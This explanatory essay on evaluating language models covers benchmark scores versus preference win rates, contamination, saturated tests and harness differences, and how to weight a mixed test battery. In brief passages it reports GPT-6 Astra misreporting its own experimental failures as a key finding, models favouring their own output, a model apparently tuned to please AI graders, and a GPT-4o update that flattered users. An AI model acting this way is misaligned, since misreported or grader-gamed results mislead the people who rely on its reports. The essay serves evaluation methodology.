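The Flan V2 and ShareGPT models are about one point apart on the benchmark average but 67 points apart on win rate. Flan V2 examples typically pair a long prompt, averaging 356 tokens, with a very short answer. A model trained on 100,000 of these will probably answer most things in a sentence or less, which suits a multiple-choice question but not a request for a travel blog post. GPT-4 favors long answers, so the Flan V2 model's 3.2% win rate is probably too low, but human readers would also be disappointed by a one-line blog post.

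Fine-tuning LLaMA on GPT-4's answers, which produced GPT4-Alpaca, lowered its benchmark average by a point even though it made the model much better at following instructions. Wang and colleagues didn't run AlpacaEval on the untuned model because it had so little ability to follow instructions. After training, it usually beat text-davinci-003 on that test.

### Questions with short, fixed answers

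A program can mark an answer only if the answer is short enough to compare with a key or can be tested in some other way, so people who build benchmarks tend to choose questions with such answers. An MMLU question supplies four options, so the model never has to decide what to cover, how much to explain or when to stop. Wang and colleagues point out that ShareGPT users ask for things like educational role-play, fan fiction and help with formatting a résumé. It would be hard to write an answer key for any of these.

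Most benchmark questions also end after one reply, while the ShareGPT conversations average 3.2 exchanges. To answer a follow-up, a model must keep track of what it has already said and how the user responded. In the MT-Bench experiment, human raters favoured Claude and GPT-3.5 more strongly on the second turn than on the first. Zheng and colleagues took this to mean that longer conversations reveal differences in ability that single questions don't.

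Benchmark questions also usually specify the task exactly, while real users often leave the model to infer what they want. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, seems to have trouble with this. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and most feedback on it has been negative. This is a blogger's reading of user reactions, not a survey, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said the company had more work to do to make its models "nice to work with".

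### One model, two scores

Benchmark scores also depend on the form of answer required. Training on SuperNI, another collection of language tasks that Wang and colleagues tried, raised LLaMA 13B's MMLU score from 42.3% to 49.7% but cut its score on the reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard from 39.3% to 4.5%. The model is unlikely to have lost nearly all its ability to reason. On BIG-Bench Hard, the researchers had models write out their reasoning before answering. SuperNI's answers average only 39 tokens, so the model may have learned to skip this step. That can't be the whole explanation, because Flan V2's answers are even shorter and the model trained on it scored 40.8%.

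Much stronger models have this problem as well. ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a model can explore and solve unfamiliar environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, recorded two scores for GPT-6 Astra, the version before 6.2: 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test) and 99.9% with an adapter for the provider's own system (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%*, 2026). The standard run already used the model's maximum reasoning effort, so too little reasoning doesn't explain the lower score.

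Both figures are correct. The higher one better shows what the model can do with software that suits it, and the lower one how it performs when every model has to use the same software. But a reader who compared this model's 99.9% with a rival's score from the standard harness could easily believe in a 37-point lead that came entirely from the set-up.

### Questions the model has seen before

Most benchmarks are public, so their questions and answers can end up in the text that developers collect for training. Suppose a model would get a share a of new questions right, and has memorised the answers to a share c of the benchmark. Its score will then be

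c + (1 − c)a

If a is 60% and c is 20%, the model scores 68%. An equally capable model that had never seen the questions would score 60% and rank well behind it.

Outsiders rarely know how much of a benchmark was in a model's training data, because they can't search that data. They can instead test the model on new questions of the same kind and see whether its score drops, as researchers did when they altered the questions in GSM8K. But it is difficult to make the new test exactly as hard as the old one.

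Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran a check like this with the video game *Slay the Spire*, which is nearly ten years old, so models' training data includes a lot about it. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its runs at the game's hardest difficulty and 35% at the hardest difficulty of the sequel, which came out in 2026. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, but the estimated win rate for top human players rises only from 85% to about 95%. The model won a fifth as often as those players in the original and over a third as often in the sequel, so there is no sign that its score on the original came mainly from text about the game in its training data. However, some of what it learned from that text probably carried over to the sequel, and training on text about a game is different from training on the answers to a test.

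Benchmarks can have problems other than leakage. In October 2026, Epoch AI published reviews of eight benchmarks. It verified one, found three flawed, and didn't have enough information to judge the other four. The eight weren't a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate how common flawed benchmarks are, but they do show that a published score doesn't guarantee a sound test.

### Scores with no room left to rise

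A benchmark stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of the maths benchmark FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI calls the first result saturated and describes the other two as the limit of what those tests can measure.

When a model's score is close to 100%, even a large improvement barely changes it. A model that makes half as many mistakes as one that scores 98% gets only 99%. If 2% of the answer key is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score 98%, and a model that scores higher must have matched some of the errors.

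Harder tests help for a while. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Another approach is to use unsolved problems, whose answers can't leak because they don't exist yet. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* discusses one such benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, which consists of research questions in mathematics. But this approach won't help to test whether a model can write a good report.

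### Tied on benchmarks, 17 points apart at work

Averaging many benchmarks makes a score less dependent on any one of them, but it can also hide differences between kinds of task. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number, gave GPT-6 Astra 166 when it came out, compared with 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On the software engineering benchmarks alone, GPT-6 Astra was three points behind, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

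The next versions of these models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, were roughly tied on the index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how Epoch AI then gave six models real tasks that its staff do and graded the results by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 was 17 points higher. None of the six met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

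The October 2026 round had 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports, building interactive data tools and planning experiments. Each model got about as much context as a new employee, a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt with no human help. A model's score on a task was the share of items it met on a rubric that Epoch would use for a person's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that a score of 65% doesn't mean a task is 65% done, because the model may have met the easier items. If an employee had handed in any of this work, Epoch would have rejected it or asked for changes.

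GPT-6 Astra made one of the mistakes in a pilot experiment on other models. It set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone casting a quick preference vote between two write-ups might well have chosen the one with this striking result. To spot the problem, a grader had to know how such experiments work and check how this one had been set up.

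Other faults were easy to see. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 included so much information that the chart was hard to read, which an ordinary voter would probably have noticed too. But a voter only has to pick the better of two charts. Epoch's graders had to decide whether a chart was good enough to use, so two bad ones could both fail.

Using a model for this kind of grading would be risky. Hong reports that the models preferred their own output to better work by people, and Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly.

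### How much weight can the 17 points bear?

Eleven tasks are too few to measure the gap between two models precisely. If each model's task scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and the tasks are independent, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 8.5 points (20 × √(2/11)). If the November round was about the same size as October's, a 17-point gap would be twice that standard error, so the gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

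In October, Hong and colleagues found GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 tied at 65%. If the two rounds are comparable, the new Fable was much better at Epoch's work than the old one, but the new Astra was no better than its predecessor. Yet Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that the same Astra update gained five points on the Intelligence Index, a different collection of benchmarks. That index also ranks Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, so at least one set of benchmarks identified the stronger model.

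Not every test of realistic work favours Fable. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, despite being weak at software engineering. It also leads Fable 5.2 by 1318 to 1271 in a test by Artificial Analysis in which people rate interactive 3D scenes. If those ratings follow the Elo formula, Astra would win about 57% of direct comparisons. So the Epoch result is good evidence about the research, writing and design that Epoch does, but much weaker evidence about which model is better in general.

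The finding that models do worse on real projects than their benchmark scores suggest has stronger support, because a much broader test had a similar result. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work, and count it as a success only if it is at least as good. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best model in July 2026, Claude Fable 5, succeeded on about 16% of projects.

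### Should preference remain the main measure?

Some people would make preference the main measure of assistants and use benchmarks to supplement it. Zheng and colleagues come close to this view when they call human preferences "a direct measure of a chatbot's utility" in open-ended conversation.

The argument for open-ended judgements is that an assistant is meant to help its users, and they know things about what they want that a benchmark's designer doesn't, including things they never put into words. A benchmark score matters only if it predicts whether the model will help, and the Flan V2 model shows that this prediction can fail badly. Votes also cover whatever people choose to ask, including tasks nobody has thought to test. Pairwise voting has no fixed ceiling, since a better model can always win more often. On this view, if users can't notice a ten-point difference between two models'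 MMLU scores, it isn't clear why it should matter to them.

That last step is the weak one, because people often can't tell when an answer is wrong but may still suffer for it. Someone who asks about a tax rule may not discover a mistake until a year later, if ever. The argument works much better for a birthday poem, where the reader's reaction is most of what matters, or for a short program that the user can run immediately. Even reactions to tone can change over time, as OpenAI found when a GPT-4o update that had pleased users in a short trial turned out to flatter them.

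The preferences that count seem to be informed ones, meaning what people would choose after checking the facts and living with the consequences. Epoch's grading comes much closer to this than a vote on Arena does, but somebody still has to do the checking. When a question has a known answer, an answer key is by far the easiest way to do it. Zheng and colleagues recommend testing models with both preference-based and standard benchmarks.

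## How is a mixed battery built and read?

Zheng and colleagues combined preference-based and standard benchmarks in what they called a hybrid evaluation framework, because no single benchmark in their results was enough to determine which model was best. With a model judge, a developer can run both kinds quickly without recruiting raters. Wang and colleagues similarly advised using judged scores only as one part of a larger evaluation. However, Feuer and colleagues listed 19 post-training methods from 2022 to 2024, and for eight of them the main paper relied on model judges alone.

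A mixed battery is a planned set of tests that includes both open-ended judgements and standard benchmarks. Running MMLU and AlpacaEval together would technically count, but the results are hard to interpret unless someone has decided beforehand what they should show.

### From a claim to a list of tests

Building a battery starts with a claim about the model. "As good as ChatGPT" is too vague because it doesn't specify the tasks. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that is supposed to be accurate and helpful when it answers questions from a collection of documents. "Accurate" might mean that the documents support every factual claim, that dates and numbers match the source, and that the chatbot declines to answer when the documents don't contain enough information. "Helpful" might mean that it replies within five seconds, suggests practical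 next steps and avoids jargon.

Most of the accuracy checks can have an answer key. Somebody writes questions whose answers are in the documents, adds some that the documents can't answer, and records what the chatbot should do in each case. A program can time the replies. But checking whether a suggested next step is useful requires open-ended prompts and a person or model to judge the answers.

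The list is longer for a general assistant. Wang and colleagues wanted to know how close models trained on public data came to ChatGPT. They listed factual knowledge, reasoning, languages other than English, coding, safety and open-ended instructions, and picked at least one test for each. For open-ended instructions they used AlpacaEval, whose prompts come from five earlier collections and so don't reflect just one research group's idea of what people ask.

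Some of the open-ended prompts should cover the same subjects as the benchmarks. In the ChatGPT imitation study, the crowd workers never saw code, so we can't tell from their ratings whether they would have noticed the imitation models' coding errors. If a battery has a maths benchmark, a few requests to solve and explain a maths problem will help show whether the judge notices wrong answers.

### Keeping the conditions fixed

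A win rate depends on the judge, the judge's prompt and the opponent, so these should be the same for every model, as should any length correction and reference answers. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes how the company does this for AA-Briefcase, a test of office work that forms part of its index. For each pairwise comparison, the company draws one judge from a panel of three models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It fixes one model's rating at 1000 and freezes every other model's contribution to the index when that model is added, so published scores don't change as new models arrive.

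Standard benchmarks also need care, because their scores depend on how the test is run. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), Stanford CRFM complained that developers were using non-standard prompts, which made their MMLU scores hard to compare. Feuer and colleagues found that changing how a program selects a model's words could shift its LiveBench score by 3%. Using the wrong chat template (the markers that separate the user's text from the model's) had a far larger effect on small models.

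A battery should also include the base model and a strong reference model. With both, an evaluator can work out how much of the gap the training closed:

share of gap closed = (model − base) / (reference − base)

The 13B model that Wang and colleagues trained only on human-written data solved 38.5% of the GSM8K maths problems, about half of ChatGPT's 76.0%. The untuned LLaMA 13B had already solved 14.5%, so the training closed 39% of the gap between LLaMA and ChatGPT. On HumanEval the same model scored slightly below LLaMA, so the share of the gap it closed is −6%. This measure is unreliable when the gap is small. On TyDiQA, LLaMA was less than nine points behind ChatGPT, and one of the fine-tuned models has a share of −226%.

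Base models usually don't follow instructions well enough to take the open-ended part, so the best comparison for that part is often the same model before its latest stage of training. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, gives separate scores for each step of post-training, which makes it easier to find the step that caused a gain or a loss.

### Unseen tests and margins of error

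Developers train many versions of a model and use test scores to choose between them. Each choice makes the score a little too optimistic, just as the highest-rated of 27 equal models has probably been lucky. Developers can address this by keeping some tests out of the process until the end. *Apertus* (2025) kept one group of benchmarks out of all development decisions. *OPEN-1B* (2026) uses a suite from an earlier open model, OLMo 2, that divides its tests in the same way. MMLU and Natural Questions are for development, while GSM8K and MMLU-Pro are among the held-out tests.

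Reserving a test for evaluation doesn't keep its questions out of the training data. Private questions are less likely to leak, but outsiders can't check them for mistakes. Stanford's HELM leaderboards are open instead, and Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) promises full access to every request and response. A battery can include both private and open tests. The evaluator should write down the tests and their weights before seeing any results, because it is otherwise tempting to report only the favourable ones.

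Every score needs a margin of error. Arena's leaderboard rates Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1436 and an experimental Amazon model at 1435 in one occupational category. Gemini's rating comes from 22,455 votes and has a margin of 5 points either side, while the Amazon model's comes from only 604 votes and has a margin of 23, so the Amazon model could easily be 20 points better or worse than Gemini.

On a standard benchmark, an evaluator can make the comparison more precise by looking at individual questions. Suppose that out of n questions, model A alone gets b right and model B alone gets c right. The difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is about

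√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

If model A gets 300 of 500 questions right and model B gets 280, the difference is 4 points. Treating the two scores as independent gives a standard error of 3.1 points, which makes the lead unconvincing. If the models differ on only 60 questions and A wins 40 of those, comparing them question by question gives a standard error of 1.5 points, and the lead is unlikely to be luck. This calculation requires each model's result on every question, which is a good reason to publish those results as well as the averages.

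### What real batteries contain

In 2023, Wang and colleagues evaluated Tülu on five standard benchmarks and AlpacaEval, and their main tables average the six with equal weight. They reported safety and expert ratings separately. SOS-Bench, from Feuer and colleagues, combines 19 benchmarks without any judge. It scores knowledge, instruction following and safety separately, each with a 95% confidence interval.

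The Allen Institute for AI, where most of the Tülu researchers worked, still includes AlpacaEval in its battery. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports scores on 15 standard benchmarks in five groups, plus the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval under the heading "Chat". Its main table gives no overall average.

Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, which Feuer and colleagues treated as a standard benchmark, also has an open-ended part. It lists WildBench, which uses open-ended requests from real users, alongside MMLU-Pro, GPQA and IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions that a program can check. HELM went into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026.

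Artificial Analysis still updates its Intelligence Index. Version 5.0.1 has nine tests in four categories:

| Category (25% each) | Tests and their share of the index |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt v2 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

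AA-Briefcase is the only test in which judges choose the better of two answers. They compare analysis and presentation, but the final rating also includes checks against a list of requirements, so preference determines less than 15% of the index. Some of the other tests also use model judges, but those judges check each answer against a key or a list of criteria. Accuracy on the factual questions of AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the index, and avoiding made-up answers counts for 5%.

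The battery changes quickly. Artificial Analysis lists nine tests for version 4.1.1, from earlier in 2026. Five are gone from version 5.0.1, and the other four remain only in newer or harder forms. Scores from the two versions therefore can't be compared.

### Two models and four averages

Results from Wang and colleagues illustrate how much the weights matter. The table compares two versions of LLaMA 13B, one fine-tuned on the mixture of human-written datasets and the other on GPT4-Alpaca. All figures are percentages or scores out of 100.

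| Test | LLaMA 13B | Human-written data | GPT4-Alpaca | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 42.3 | 50.2 | 46.9 | 67.9 |
| GSM8K | 14.5 | 38.5 | 16.5 | 76.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 39.3 | 39.6 | 38.8 | 66.1 |
| TyDiQA | 43.2 | 47.0 | 23.5 | 51.9 |
| HumanEval | 28.6 | 25.0 | 36.6 | 88.4 |
| **Average of these five** | 33.6 | 40.1 | 32.5 | 70.1 |
| AlpacaEval win rate | – | 35.0 | 63.1 | 83.6 |
| Toxic answers (lower is better) | 82.6 | 76.9 | 1.2 | 27.7 |
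| TruthfulQA | 23.6 | 32.1 | 56.7 | 75.2 |

The human-data model is 7.6 points ahead on the benchmark average, while GPT4-Alpaca is 28.1 points ahead on win rate. Which one comes out on top overall depends on how the evaluator combines the scores:

| Method | Human-written data | GPT4-Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Five benchmarks and AlpacaEval, one sixth each | 39.2 | 37.6 |
| Benchmark average and AlpacaEval, half each | 37.5 | 47.8 |
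| First method without TyDiQA, one fifth each | 37.7 | 40.4 |
| First method with the two safety tests, one eighth each | 36.3 | 47.6 |

The first row is the average that Wang and colleagues published. The human-data model leads in it, but the ranking reverses once AlpacaEval has more than about 21% of the weight. It also reverses if the evaluator drops the multilingual test, which would be reasonable for an assistant that only has to work in English. Adding safety gives GPT4-Alpaca a lead of more than 11 points. (For this row, the toxicity score counts as the percentage of answers that weren't toxic.)

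The published lead of 1.6 points may also be partly due to chance. If the two models' results are independent, the small GSM8K and HumanEval tests alone give the lead a standard error of about 1.1 points.

GPT4-Alpaca had a high win rate but no average gain over the untuned LLaMA on the five benchmarks. That average is also misleading, because a fall of almost 20 points on TyDiQA offsets an average gain on the other four benchmarks, where GPT4-Alpaca scores 34.7 and LLaMA 31.2.

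The full profile should therefore appear beside any average. Readers can then see that GPT4-Alpaca is the better choice for help with coding in English but not for arithmetic. The same applies to current models. Raschka, who publishes profiles of models, notes that Mistral Large 4 scores 26.0 overall on the Artificial Analysis index, but 40.6 for knowledge work and 13.0 for science.

Feuer and colleagues suggest a rule that needs no weights. They would call one model better aligned than another only if it does better on knowledge, instruction following and safety. But such a rule often can't rank two models. On the eight tests above, for example, each model wins four.

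### Weights that nobody chose

Tests whose scores vary more have more influence on an equally weighted average. Among the 13B models that Wang and colleagues trained on single datasets, MMLU scores ranged from 30.4% to 50.6% and AlpacaEval win rates from 3.2% to 70.5%. The win rate can therefore change the average more than three times as much as MMLU can.

Elo ratings have no natural zero or maximum, so the builder of an index must also choose how to rescale them. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from a model's AA-Briefcase rating, divides by 2,000, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. The test has a 15% weight, so a lead of 100 rating points is worth 5% of the test, or 0.75 points on the whole index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double the effect of that lead without changing the official weight.

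The size of each test can matter too. In SOS-Bench, 85% of the items concern safety, and one test of social bias accounts for 38%. Scoring the three areas separately keeps safety from outweighing the other two. But Feuer and colleagues average the accuracies "by the size of the test set". If that means larger tests get more weight, MMLU-Pro makes up over half of the world knowledge score and coding less than 1%. The instruction-following score has a wide margin of error because it is based on only 740 items.

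Redundant tests give extra weight to whatever they measure. Across the ten models in the main table of *Olmo 3*, scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME maths competitions have a correlation of 0.996, so once we know one, the other adds almost nothing to the ranking. AlpacaEval and AIME 2025 scores have a correlation of only about 0.5 across the nine models with both, so AlpacaEval adds much more.

Averaging within each group first limits this problem, but it changes the result. In the same table, Qwen 2.5 32B has the highest AlpacaEval win rate, 81.9%, but solves only 13.4% of the AIME 2025 problems. The 32B model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 has a win rate of 26.2% and solves 56.3%. In a plain average of all 16 tests, the distilled model leads by 11 points, because four tests are about maths and only one is about chat. If each of the six groups counts equally, its lead shrinks to less than 2 points.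 Neither method is correct in general. The weights should reflect how often the intended users need each ability and how much a failure would harm them.

A redundant test can still be worth keeping as a check. For example, the model distilled from R1 scored 14 points lower on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, the largest drop of any model in the table. It may be less suited to the newer problems, or the older ones may have leaked into its training data.

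### How to read a disagreement

When a model's win rate rises but its benchmark scores don't, its answers may have improved in ways the benchmarks don't cover, such as clarity or completeness, or they may only look better. To find out which, an evaluator can take a sample of the comparisons the model won, put both answers into the same layout and tone without changing their claims, and have the judge compare them again. Someone should also check whether the claims are correct. If the wins disappear, they came from style, but if they remain and the claims are correct, the model made a real improvement that the benchmarks didn't measure.

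The opposite happened when Vicuna-7B was trained on more conversations. Its MMLU score rose, but its MT-Bench score did not. The model may have gained knowledge that MT-Bench's questions didn't require or that the judge missed. The MMLU gain could also come from MMLU questions that leaked into the training data, or from practice with the test format. New questions on the same subjects, in a different format, would show whether the knowledge is real. If it is, the next step is to ask open-ended questions that require it and give the judge reference answers. A higher score on those questions would mean that the original prompts were too easy or that the judge needed the reference answers.

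A model's benchmark score can fall after fine-tuning because the model has lost an ability or because it answers in a different form. Either could explain GPT4-Alpaca's result on TyDiQA. Wang and colleagues suspect that models lose ability in other languages when the training data is almost entirely English. But TyDiQA scores a reply by the words it shares with the expected answer, so a correct full sentence loses marks, as it can on Natural Questions. To find out which explanation is right, someone who knows the language could mark the same replies for correctness, regardless of wording. If most are correct, the problem is the format. If most are wrong but the model does well on similar questions in English, it has probably lost some of its ability in other languages.

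Multiple-choice questions allow a quicker check, because a program can score them in two ways. It can take the most probable option, as in the imitation study's MMLU test, or extract the choice from the model's written answer. RLHF Book's *Lecture 12* notes that extracting answers has led to formatting bugs. If a model does well when scored by probabilities but badly when scored on written answers, it probably still has the knowledge. *Represented but misread* (2026) studies this kind of change inside models by comparing six open base models with their post-trained versions. According to its subtitle, post-training alters how models "read out what they represent".

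Good benchmark scores with a low win rate often mean that the answers are unpleasant to read. The Flan V2 model's replies were probably too short, and R1-Zero mixed languages. In *Olmo 3*, a model distilled from R1 scored 92.6% on a maths benchmark but won only 26.2% of its AlpacaEval comparisons. Someone should first read a few answers to check that the software didn't cut them off or send the judge the model's reasoning instead of its final reply. Then another model can rewrite the answers clearly without adding information. If the win rate rises a lot, the content was good enough and the developer needs to fix the presentation. If it barely changes, the model is probably worse at ordinary requests than at maths.

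If two judges rank the models differently and a third judge from another company changes the ranking again, probably either the models are too close for these judges to separate or the judges favour different kinds of answers. More prompts will help only in the first case. Experts can tell which case it is by checking a sample of the answers on which the judges disagreed. This also works when a model judge disagrees with human voters, provided the experts have enough time to look things up.

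### What a battery costs

Based on earlier studies, Commey estimates that scoring a thousand items costs roughly a cent with an answer key, $10 to $50 with a model judge, and over $1,000 with human raters. At those prices, comparing each of five models with the same opponent on 500 prompts, in both orders, would take 5,000 judgements and cost $50 to $250 with a model judge or over $5,000 with people. Careful fact-checking would cost far more.

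These prices leave out the cost of running the tested model, which can be the larger expense when a task takes hours of computer time. Since June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) has published each model's average cost, time and output length per task beside its index score. These figures also help buyers, who may prefer a slightly weaker model that costs much less.

The usual way to save money is to use fewer questions. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Lite* (2023) has only five of MMLU's 57 subjects. That is enough for a rough comparison, but a model's weakness in law or medicine might not show up. Cutting redundant tests loses less information. For their base models, Ettinger and colleagues grouped tasks that measure similar abilities, added questions to noisy tests and removed some of the noisiest.

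Developers can also run different parts of the battery at different times. Commey recommends a fixed set of 50 to 200 cases, small enough to run after every change. A set that size can catch a serious failure but not a small decline, because with 100 cases and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points. The model judge can then compare the more promising versions, and experts can review the final candidates and any cases where the other tests disagree.

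The quick set should cover every ability in the claim, because a change that fixes one problem can cause another. In Commey's experiment, stricter instructions about output format helped two small models extract data correctly. But in a different task, which required answers with citations from supplied documents, adding general rules to the user's prompt reduced the number of cases one of the models passed from 26 of 30 to 9.
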